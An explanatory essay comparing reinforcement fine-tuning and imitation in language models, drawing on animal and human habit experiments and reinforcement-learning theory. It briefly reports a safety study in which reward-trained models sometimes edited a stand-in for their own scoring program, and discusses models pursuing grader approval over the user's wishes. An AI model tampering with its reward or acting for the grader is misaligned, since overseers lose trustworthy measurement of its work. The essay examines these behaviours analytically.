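# Testing whether reinforcement fine-tuning makes language models more goal-directed than imitation

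## Imitation, reinforcement and the meaning of "goal-directed"

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its initial training on a large body of text. It takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, makes the model more likely to produce the example answers it is trained on. Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own answers by their results and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because only RL scores results, it might produce models that act for the sake of results, or it might only strengthen whatever responses happened to earn a reward. Psychologists faced the same uncertainty about rats that press levers for food, and the tests they devised make the question precise.

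Suppose a developer trains a language model to operate a web shop, and in every training task the user wants the blue version of some item. After training, the agent reliably buys blue. A later user's profile mentions that she has repainted her kitchen and now returns blue items. The agent reads the profile and still buys her a blue kettle. We can't tell why from the purchase alone. The product page may trigger the purchase because similar purchases earned reward in training, regardless of whether the user still wants blue. The agent may have missed the line in the profile. Or perhaps it chooses whatever it expects to be marked correct by the grader, the automated process that scores its purchases, and the grader still rewards blue.

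The case is hypothetical, but its elements are common. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains an agent on real shopping sessions, using the item the customer finally bought as the reward signal. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the premise that users' preferences change over time, which makes a fixed way of responding inadequate.

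### The two objectives

SFT works on pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y. The model gives every possible answer a probability, π(y | x), which it builds up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). These probabilities are the model's policy, π. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, state the loss that training minimises in its usual form:

L(π) = − Σ log π(y | x), summed over the example pairs.

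If the model gives an example answer a probability of 0.25, that example adds about 1.39 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds about 0.69. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the total loss. For the shopping agent, an example is a record of somebody's clicks, and the loss is higher when the model gives those clicks a lower probability. The results of the clicks affect training only through the developer's choice of examples.

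RL has no example answers. The model reads a prompt and samples an answer from its own policy. The grader returns a score r(x, y), say 1 if the basket holds the blue kettle and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then shifts the weights so that higher-scoring answers become more probable, and the cycle starts again with fresh samples. The objective, which training maximises, is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y sampled from π.

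The first term is the expected reward. The second is an optional penalty for moving the policy away from a reference model π₀, usually the model before RL began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Murphy's (2025) survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal in general terms as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward. This wording is easy to misread, because expected reward is the objective of the training procedure and not necessarily of the trained model. After training, the grader is gone and only the weights remain, which may or may not represent anything about reward. Theorists dispute whether RL produces models that pursue reward at all, and the definition does not resolve that dispute.

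### Where imitation and reinforcement coincide

SFT and RL are more similar than their objectives suggest. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares their gradients, which give the directions of the training steps. Both gradients contain the term ∇ log π(y | x), the change in the model's parameters that makes answer y more probable. SFT applies this change to the example answers with equal weight, while RL applies it to the model's own answers, weighting each by its reward. If the reward is either 0 or 1, failed answers contribute nothing, so RL is much like training the model to imitate its own successes.

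Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the exact relation. Write ρ for the model's probability of success. Sample answers, keep the successful ones and compute the imitation loss L₊ on those. Filtering multiplies the frequency of each answer by r/ρ, so a failure gets weight zero and a success gets weight 1/ρ. It follows that

−∇L₊ = (1/ρ) · ∇ρ.

The left side is the imitation step, and the right side is the policy-gradient step, the basic step of RL, multiplied by a constant. So the first step of training a model to imitate its own successes is an RL step.

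The equality holds only while the model being trained is still the model that produced the samples. If training continues on the same batch, the model moves toward a fixed target, which is the old policy restricted to its successes. This target can be only slightly better than the old policy. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay off with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A model that picks each arm half the time and then perfectly imitates its successes will pick the better arm 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to always picking it. Further improvement requires fresh samples in each round. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a model trains on many problems at once, the policy gradient weights each problem by its success rate. Imitation that weights all problems equally omits this factor, so its combined update can point in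 a different direction from the policy gradient.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every reward is +1 and the data come from a fixed source independent of the model. If reward training makes models more goal-directed than imitation does, the cause must therefore lie in the rewards, the source of the data, or both.

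The most obvious of these is who produced the data. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) points out that SFT can learn from an expert's answers, while RL depends on the model finding successes by repeated sampling. An expert's record shows one route to the kettle, whereas a batch of the model's own attempts, some scored 1 and some 0, carries information about which clicks affected the outcome.

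Under a plain 0/1 reward, a failed answer contributes nothing to the update and loses probability only because successful answers gain it. Most current methods also push failures down directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward, which gives failures a negative weight. Samineni and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that with 0/1 rewards this amounts to weighted supervised learning on good and bad answers together. Averaged over infinitely many samples, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the direction of the update, but it can matter a good deal with the handful of samples per prompt used in real training.

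The penalty is the weakest of the three differences. Samineni and colleagues cite work in which the penalty had little effect on performance, and some developers leave it out.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the combined effect of these differences on one task. He trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base to solve counting puzzles, either with GRPO and no penalty or by imitation of the model's own correct answers. Both methods used the same prompts and checking program, but only imitation got a 27-run search for good settings. On prompts that the untrained model sometimes solves, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on new puzzles and imitation reached 66.9%. Three rounds of imitation, each on samples from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The remaining gap combines the effects of GRPO's use of failures, 300 refreshes of the samples instead of three,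 higher learning rate and larger number of samples. Chaudhry notes that other groups found filtered imitation close to GRPO when they resampled at every iteration, so the gap may be due more to stale data than to reward.

He also found that GRPO did not widen the set of puzzles the model could solve in 64 attempts. The untrained model already solved 98% of them within that limit. RL made occasional successes reliable. It could have done this by strengthening responses the model already had or by making the model better at selecting answers for their result, and measuring accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

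Few current models are trained purely by imitation or purely by reinforcement. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of SFT, a large round of RL, a second round of SFT on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, and then RL again. The Qwen3 models followed a similar order. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL stage that starts from each SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for agents in the physical world, adds an imitation stage between two RL stages. It filters solutions written by the RL-trained model and trains a fresh copy of the original checkpoint to imitate them, so the copy learns by imitation what the first model learned from reward. Knowing that a model is "RL-trained" therefore reveals little about its history. The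 useful comparison is between copies of one checkpoint that differ only in their last stage of training.

### What makes an action goal-directed

In behavioural neuroscience, an action is goal-directed if the agent represents which action brings which outcome and acts on what that outcome is worth now. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, give a testable version of this definition. A goal-directed action changes when its causal link to its consequences changes, and also when the value of those consequences changes. Researchers first developed tests of these two conditions on animals. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless and checks whether the action stops. In contingency degradation, the experimenter breaks the dependence of the outcome on the action, for instance by giving the reward whether or not the animal acts (Mannella, Gurney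 and Baldassarre, 2013, *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*).

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, whom Hommel (2021) discusses in *GOALIATH*, called the conditions the belief criterion and the desire criterion. The tests do not depend on these mental terms. A language model meets the belief criterion if something in its computation links this button to a blue kettle, and it meets the desire criterion if the kettle's present worth affects the click.

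A goal-directed agent must also combine its knowledge of consequences with its sense of their value. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (2014), a review of psychiatric research, lists three ways goal-directed action can break down: poor knowledge of consequences, a faulty sense of their value, or a failure to integrate the two. A shopping agent with the third problem might correctly answer that a button buys the blue kettle and that the user returns blue things, but still press the button.

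Goal-directed action is usually contrasted with habit, a response that a cue triggers because training attached it to that cue, whatever its outcome is now worth. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that failing the tests does not prove an agent is habitual, because an agent that is confused, forgetful or has trouble integrating what it knows fails them too. An action can also be both habitual and goal-directed, a point that *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) takes from research on humans. "Goal-directed" therefore describes a particular action in a particular situation, and an agent could buy kettles by habit while choosing delivery dates by their consequences. One model is more goal-directed than another if its actions shift more, or in more situations, when outcomes change.

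Three other properties are easy to confuse with this one.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. Competence is an ability, whereas goal-directedness, as used here, is a disposition. An agent that is skilled at buying blue kettles may be acting entirely out of habit, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button may still be goal-directed but mistaken about which button buys what.

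Obedience is also different from goal-directedness. If the user writes "stop buying blue" and the agent stops, it may only have learned to stop when it reads "stop". The repainted kitchen is a better test because it changes what the purchase is worth and leaves the agent to work out what to do.

Goal-directed action also doesn't require long-term aims. A rat passes the devaluation test if it stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, which takes only seconds. A model could pass both tests while making a single purchase and have no aim that lasts beyond the conversation.

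### Three outcomes a model might act for

Both conditions refer to "the outcome", but it is not obvious what that means for a language model. It could be the user's task, here a kettle that suits her kitchen, or the grader's approval, here a score of 1. It could also be an aim of the model's own, a result that neither the user requested nor the grader scores but that training left the model disposed to bring about. Short sessions could become such an aim if they happened to coincide with success in training.

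If the grader rewards exactly what users want, we cannot tell from behaviour in training whether a model is pursuing the user's task or the grader's approval. Graders often don't reward exactly that. *ShopSimulator* (2026) trained shopping agents by RL with either a loose or a strict reward. The strict reward gave better results in all four shopping scenarios, while agents trained with the loose one tended to complete the task with less care about buying the right thing. In a similar contrast, run as a control, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating a final answer in full, whether or not it was correct. The share of sampled solutions with a clearly marked answer rose from 77% to 99%, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%, compared with 78.7% under a reward for correctness. This was a single run, but it is unsurprising that training increased the behaviour the grader rewarded.

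Neither result shows that a model acted in order to gain approval. Strengthening whichever responses scored well would produce the same behaviour, even if the model had no representation of a grader. A safety experiment that Schulz and Scheuber discuss comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained models on several tasks in which a model could collect the reward without doing the work. In a small but measurable share of cases, the models went on to edit a stand-in for their own scoring program. Schulz and Scheuber still count the finding as untested, because nobody checked whether a mere description of such training would have had the same effect.

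Devaluation tests are hard to interpret because an agent can be sensitive to one of the three outcomes without being sensitive to the others. Suppose an agent keeps buying blue kettles after the user has stopped wanting them, while the grader still rewards blue. This could be habit, but it could also be goal-directed action aimed at approval, which has kept its value. If instead the user still wants blue and the grader starts rewarding red, an agent that acts for the user will keep buying blue, and will look habitual to anyone who treats reward as the relevant outcome. An agent with an aim of its own, such as keeping its sessions short, might keep buying blue through both changes and stop only when blue kettles began to make its sessions longer.

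## Evidence from animals and people: what the two tests show

Goal-directed and habitual lever pressing look the same as long as a rat wants food and pressing the lever delivers it. Devaluation removes the first condition, and contingency degradation removes the second.

### The devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. When they returned all the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats.

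To create the aversion, the experimenters paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Over several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets. They did not press the lever at this stage. If illness had followed the presses, it could have punished pressing directly, and the rats might have avoided the lever without remembering what it used to deliver.

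The control group had also been ill and come to dislike a food, though a different one, so sickness or general wariness can't explain why the other group pressed less. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The final test has to be an extinction test, in which no food is delivered, because a rat that earned the food again could learn from its bad taste to press less. Balleine and colleagues observed such learning in thirsty rats trained to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made some of the rats ill straight after drinking the sugar water. In an extinction test, these rats performed the second action less than a control group did, but the first just as often. When the experimenters later delivered the sugar water again, the same rats soon cut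 back on both actions, so a test with rewards would have hidden the difference between the two actions.

With only one lever, a drop in pressing might just mean that the rat has come to dislike the whole box. A test with two actions and two outcomes addresses this problem. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a typical procedure, in which one action earned grain pellets and another earned sugar pellets. The experimenters gave each rat free access to one of the foods for an hour, then ten minutes with both actions available and neither rewarded. They later repeated the test with the other food. Low appetite or confusion should reduce both actions, whereas a rat that knows which action brings which food will mainly reduce the action that earned the food it no longer wants. After the test, the experimenters offered both foods freely to check that the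 rats wanted less of the one they had filled up on.

### When actions stop depending on their outcomes

Rats usually pass this test after moderate training but can fail it after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews the animal work and reports that moderately trained rats work less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing for it. Adams demonstrated this overtraining effect in a classic 1982 paper. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens an association between the surroundings and the press until the surroundings alone can trigger it.

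The reward schedule also matters. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing more after training on a ratio schedule than after training on an interval schedule. On a ratio schedule, each press has some chance of producing a reward, say one in twenty, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a delay, say 30 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. A rat that presses once a second already collects nearly every reward, so pressing faster gains it almost nothing. It rarely experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it eats, which may leave it with less knowledge of what pressing achieves.

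In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the amount of training. They held the animals' heads still so that later studies can track single neurons through a microscope while a habit forms. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink on the same 30-second interval schedule, some for two days and some for seven. Before one test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had earned, and before another test, as much as it liked of the other flavour. Comparing the two tests cancels out any general effect of being full. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other, while the mice with seven days pressed about equally after either one.

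Other overtrained animals have stayed goal-directed. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported this in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Eder and Dignath (2019) describe the classic design in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. Rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. After extensive training, experimenters poisoned one food, and the rats worked less for that food in particular. The rats often still pressed for the poisoned food to some extent, which other researchers took as a sign of partial habit. Eder and Dignath suggest that the aversion may have been incomplete, or that the rats may have been checking whether the lever would still deliver nothing.

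*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that extra practice also failed to produce habits in twelve rats that moved to two training sessions a day for ten days. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions and became sensitive to it after sixteen, so overtraining cannot have caused their initial insensitivity.

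The number of available actions may explain part of this disagreement. De Wit's group cites evidence that rats with a choice between responses during training remain goal-directed after a lot of practice. Overtraining seems most likely to produce insensitivity when an animal has one response, one reward and an interval schedule. Even then it sometimes fails to, and Eder and Dignath consider the necessary conditions poorly understood.

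### Breaking the link between action and outcome

In contingency degradation, the standard measure of how much the action matters, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* also uses, is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Suppose a snack drops in 90% of the seconds in which someone presses a button and in 10% of the seconds in which they don't. ΔP is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so pressing makes a large difference. The experimenter then adds free snacks until one also drops in 90% of the seconds without a press, which lowers ΔP to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The person would now get just as many snacks by doing nothing. Because a snack still follows a press as often as before, a decline in pressing can't be due to presses going unrewarded more often.

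*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes the procedure for rats. In each second, the first press had a one-in-twenty chance of producing a pellet. During degradation, each second without a press had the same chance of producing one, which lowered ΔP from 0.05 to zero. The free pellets might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up, so the experimenters compared sessions in which the free pellets matched those earned by pressing with sessions in which they were a different kind. The rat gets free food in both, but pressing becomes useless for getting the earned kind of pellet only when the free pellets match. *Controlling one's world* describes the same control for primates working for juice.

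*Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* reports a version of the test for people, in which participants could tilt a pictured vending machine left or right. Each direction released a different snack with probability 0.2. One of the snacks also dropped with probability 0.2 when the participant did nothing for a second, so ΔP was zero for that snack and 0.2 for the other. The experimenters told participants that the machine was malfunctioning and asked them to find out which action still worked.

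Contingency degradation, unlike devaluation, cannot be done entirely without feedback, because subjects have to experience the new arrangement to learn about it. A subject that persists may be acting from habit or may be slow to notice the change.

Manusky and colleagues made the change easier to notice by reversing the contingency. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds by itself, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. Mice with two days of training pressed less, while mice with seven days kept pressing and got fewer drinks. The next day, the experimenters tested all the mice for ten minutes without rewards, and the mice with seven days of training still pressed more.

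The same researchers then silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had linked to habits. They used a drug that acts on an engineered receptor, and also gave it to control mice without the receptor. Silencing the region made overtrained mice sensitive to both devaluation and the reversed contingency. The overtrained control mice therefore probably did not persist out of ignorance. They could apparently still use what they knew about the lever and the drink, but something that depended on this region kept that knowledge from guiding their behaviour.

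### Attempts to create habits in people

Psychologists have found it much harder to produce this shift in people, but Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so in 2009. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner, then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days did not.

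De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar effect, with three other tasks and two repetitions of Tricomi's.

| Task | People | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
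| Press a key for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Instructions said that some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome than for the valued one, and longer training did not reliably weaken that difference in any of them. In the shock experiment, responses to the disconnected side fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the side still connected. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but its most heavily trained group did no worse than its least trained one. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the data favoured no training effect by about four to one.

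De Wit and colleagues do not conclude that people lack habits, because their participants still made some responses for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack experiments, and a few days of practice may be too short to form one. In one diary study, people needed 66 days on average to form a new habit. The failures show that no standard devaluation task could reliably make people insensitive to an outcome's value through extra practice.

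Contingency tests might have been more sensitive, since they depend on partly different brain circuits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people, who pressed keys for coins in two-minute blocks over three days. In the first experiment, one cue appeared in 24 training blocks and another in only 6. During training, a press paid with probability 0.6 and not pressing never paid, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, a press still paid with probability 0.6, but not pressing paid with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Over 120 one-second windows, someone who always pressed could expect about 72 payouts, compared with about 108 for someone who never pressed.

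People adapted about equally well to both cues. In the first experiment, the share of one-second windows with a press fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily trained cue and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. In an unplanned analysis of the first test block, habits appeared stronger for the heavily trained cue. Molinero and colleagues therefore made that comparison the main one in their largest experiment, where the difference disappeared.

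Habits do appear in people who have to respond very quickly. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, who trained people extensively on a set of cue-response pairings and then changed some of them. People made more habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. So the training had left a tendency that people could override, given time. A person who passes a self-paced devaluation test may therefore still have a habit. The type of response could also matter, because in most of these tests people only have to stop pressing, and some evidence suggests that deciding whether to respond at all is less prone to habit than choosing between responses.

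### Why insensitivity is not proof of habit

Two groups, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of extra training, but most of their participants failed to adjust after either amount of training. Both groups concluded that the task produced habits after only one day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed instead that many participants still wanted the snack. Participants did not have to eat what they earned during the test and could save it for later.

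To check this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants in a message that either the diamonds or the gold bars would now reduce their earnings. Of the 107 people analysed, 71 (66%) were in a group that clearly changed its responses, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Extra training did not produce more habits. The group that clearly changed included 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days, but only 31 of the 55 who trained for one, perhaps because the less practised participants found the message more confusing.

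Participants also rated the two outcomes after the message. The more they preferred the one that still paid, the more they shifted their responses towards it, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera, and found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between changes in how much people liked the snacks and changes in their pressing. All three correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. The new experiment also had no comparison group that ate its fill of a snack, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change of method. But it undermines the claim that one day of this task makes most people habitual.

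An outcome can keep its value in less obvious ways. In an experiment by Eder and Dignath, people worked for two lemonades, and a symbol associated with either one made them work harder for it. The experimenters then spoiled one lemonade with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink their winnings straight after each block of the test, the symbol for the spoiled lemonade lost its effect. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the effect returned in the second block. The lemonade tasted just as bad in both cases, but it was less of a deterrent when participants didn't have to drink it.

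In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, a single pairing of sugar water with illness did not reduce rats' lever pressing until they had tasted the sugar water again, apparently because they had not yet learned that it was now unpleasant. In their two-action experiment, rats likewise cut back on the action furthest from the reward only after tasting the sugar water again. An experimenter who skipped this second tasting might mistake a rat's outdated information for a habit.

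The snack experiments all found that people liked the devalued snack less on average, but average ratings can't rule out that some participants liked it as much as before. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend verifying the loss of value for each participant, and using outcomes that become actively bad, such as money losses. They also found that the score used to sort people into groups counted a few participants as insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome in the test. The score measured the change in pressing, and these participants had pressed very little in training. A subject has to respond often enough before the test for a drop to be visible.

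Some subjects keep responding for a devalued outcome because they don't know which action produces which outcome. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested participants' knowledge before the devaluation and excluded 16 people who had not learned which cue went with which outcome. Molinero and colleagues asked participants after each block whether pressing had produced or prevented the coins. Those who still believed that pressing produced coins were more likely to keep pressing, so their behaviour fitted their goal and their mistaken beliefs. A similar problem affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where patients often continue to work for devalued outcomes. De Wit and colleagues point to a study in which these failures were related to patients' knowledge of which response brought which outcome, not their knowledge of which cue called for which response. This suggests that the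 failures reflect weak goal-directed control more than strong habits.

A well-informed planner can also have good reasons to continue. If ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing has no downside, pressing constantly is still the best strategy. Molinero and colleagues raise this objection to the OCD experiment mentioned above, in which patients pressed more than healthy people mainly when the contingency was low but still positive. At a ΔP of exactly zero, pressing that has no downside makes no difference, so persistence remains ambiguous. A planner who wants the reward has a clear reason to stop only when pressing reduces the reward or has some other downside.

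The subject may also have a goal that the experimenter overlooked. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that some people in the snack experiments pressed out of boredom, or because they thought earning more would count as doing well. An experimenter can address these goals by offering another activity and stating what the score is for, but has to identify the competing goal first.

Finally, a planner may not apply what it has learned about the food to the test. A rat that learns in its home cage that pellets cause illness might still expect good pellets in the lever box, and press the lever to get them. It would still refuse pellets in the home cage, so checking its eating there would wrongly suggest that the devaluation had worked everywhere. Devaluing the food in the lever box, with the lever removed, would make this mistake less likely.

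## What theory predicts for each kind of training

Long training makes some animals insensitive to an outcome's value and leaves others goal-directed. The best-known explanation comes from reinforcement learning theory, which distinguishes agents that predict the consequences of their actions from agents that only remember how much reward their actions have led to. A network can learn to predict consequences even if the algorithm that trains it does not. The theory therefore does not necessarily imply that RL produces habits in language models, even though developers train them with algorithms that do not predict consequences.

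### Remembered values and predicted consequences

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, draw the rat's task as a small tree. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into a tray, and the rat eats if it then goes to the tray. If it goes to the tray without pressing, it gets nothing. A model-based agent stores this tree and the value of each outcome, and works out the value of pressing by following the branches. A model-free agent stores only one number for each action in each situation, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow but not what the reward is.

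Suppose a pellet is worth 1 until it becomes associated with illness, and 0 afterwards. The model-based agent follows the branch from the lever to the meal, finds a 0 at the end and stops pressing. The model-free agent still has a 1 stored for pressing. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule by which such numbers change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

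Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the situation that follows. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. With η = 0.1 and no discounting, the first bad pellet lowers the value of going to the tray from 1 to 0.9 but leaves the value of pressing at 1. The next press lowers the value of pressing only to 0.99. An extinction test delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn from a bad one. The missing pellets lower its stored values, but they do the same for rats that still like the food, so the two groups should press about equally.

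Daw and his co-authors propose that the brain contains both kinds of controller and uses whichever has the less uncertain estimate. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation changes the estimated value of every action that leads to it, but each step of the search adds some error. Stored values take longer to become accurate, but the agent can use them without searching. Tree search should therefore dominate early in training and stored values later, mainly for actions several steps away from the reward.

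Their simulations reproduced this pattern. After long training, lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation, while going to the tray, which is one step from the food, stayed sensitive. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more possibilities, so the stored values remain uncertain and tree search continues to control behavior. This would explain why Rescorla and Colwill's rats were still goal-directed after extensive training. The simulations match the direction of the animal results but not their size. The evidence about the tray is also weak, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only after pooling several groups of rats, some with brain lesions.

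The human experiments fit the theory less well. De Wit and colleagues found no reliable effect of extra training in five attempts. This result is consistent with the theory if people search short decision trees with little error, but then the theory no longer predicts when a habit should appear.

Some agents fall between the two types. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, in which an agent stores how often each situation leads to each later situation, M(s, s̃), and stores the worth of those situations separately. It then multiplies and adds:

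V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) · R(s̃).

If pressing leads to food with weight 1 in M and food is worth 1 in R, pressing has value 1. When the food becomes worthless, its value in R drops to 0 and so does the value of pressing, without any further practice. But if the lever stops producing food, M keeps its old weight until new experience corrects it, so the agent keeps pressing. The agent therefore passes the devaluation test but adapts slowly in the contingency test. Passing the devaluation test doesn't show that an agent can work out the effects of a change in how its environment works.

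### Why model-free training need not produce habits

GRPO and other policy-gradient methods are model-free because they don't estimate how the web shop will respond to a click. If model-free learning always produced habits, a model trained this way would keep buying blue kettles even after the user had repainted her kitchen and no longer wanted a blue one.

The inference works for the simulated agents because they are tables of numbers, and the learning algorithm determines everything they can compute. A language model, however, is a large network that learned a great deal about consequences in its initial training, and it can write out its reasoning before it acts. "Model-free" describes how RL changes the weights, and the changed weights may still perform model-based computations. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which recurrent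 networks, which carry information from one step to the next, developed such computations under similar training.

SFT uses no reward, so it does not fit into the mapping. It has a closer counterpart in a different theory of habits.

### Habits as repetition

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that habits involve no values, not even stored ones. On their account, a habit system strengthens whatever action the animal often takes in a situation, regardless of how it turns out. Model-based and model-free learning both estimate value, so both would belong to the goal-directed system. Part of the evidence is that habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on clearly separable brain circuits, whereas model-based and model-free learning recruit largely overlapping ones, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour.

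The habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system chose, so a deliberate choice can become a habit through repetition. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never, until the reward rates swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was now better. The habit system favoured A until long after the swap, because it started to change only once the agent was choosing B consistently.

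A more recent experiment supports the idea that brains have such a mechanism. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was low or high. The mice needed the tail of the striatum for this task, and dopamine release there tracked movement rather than reward. The release shrank as the mice learned, grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, and did not change significantly when rewards were unexpectedly large or small. Stimulating it biased the mice towards repeating the choice they had just made. The researchers interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's past behaviour predicted it. They also found that this signal could not support reward-guided learning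 on its own.

The gradient of SFT has the same form. A language model gives each possible answer a a score z(a) and converts the scores into probabilities. When the example answer is y, a little calculus shows that

∂ log π(y) / ∂z(a) = 1[a = y] − π(a),

where 1[a = y] is 1 for the example answer and 0 for every other answer. An answer that the model gave a probability of 0.2 gets an upward push of 0.8, and one that it gave 0.95 gets only 0.05. Since RL only weights this push by the reward, SFT is formally a repetition rule, and RL is one that acts only on successes.

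Whether this makes SFT produce stronger habits depends on what the examples repeat. If an expert always buys blue, the model learns to buy blue, but if the expert buys whatever colour the user's profile indicates, the model can reduce its loss only by learning how the colour depends on the profile. The repetition rule then strengthens a dependence on the user's wishes, which a devaluation test measures. The rewarded answers in RL can likewise be uniform or varied.

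### A default policy that absorbs practice

Moskovitz and colleagues derive habits from an advantage of simplicity. Their agent has two recurrent networks of the same size with the same inputs. One produces a default policy π₀, and the other produces the policy π that actually selects actions. Training maximises

E[reward] − λ · [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)].

L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, π₀. Adding noise to that policy's weights keeps the complexity low. L(π | π₀) is the KL divergence between π and π₀. The agent therefore does best if the default policy handles common cases simply and π overrides it only when necessary.

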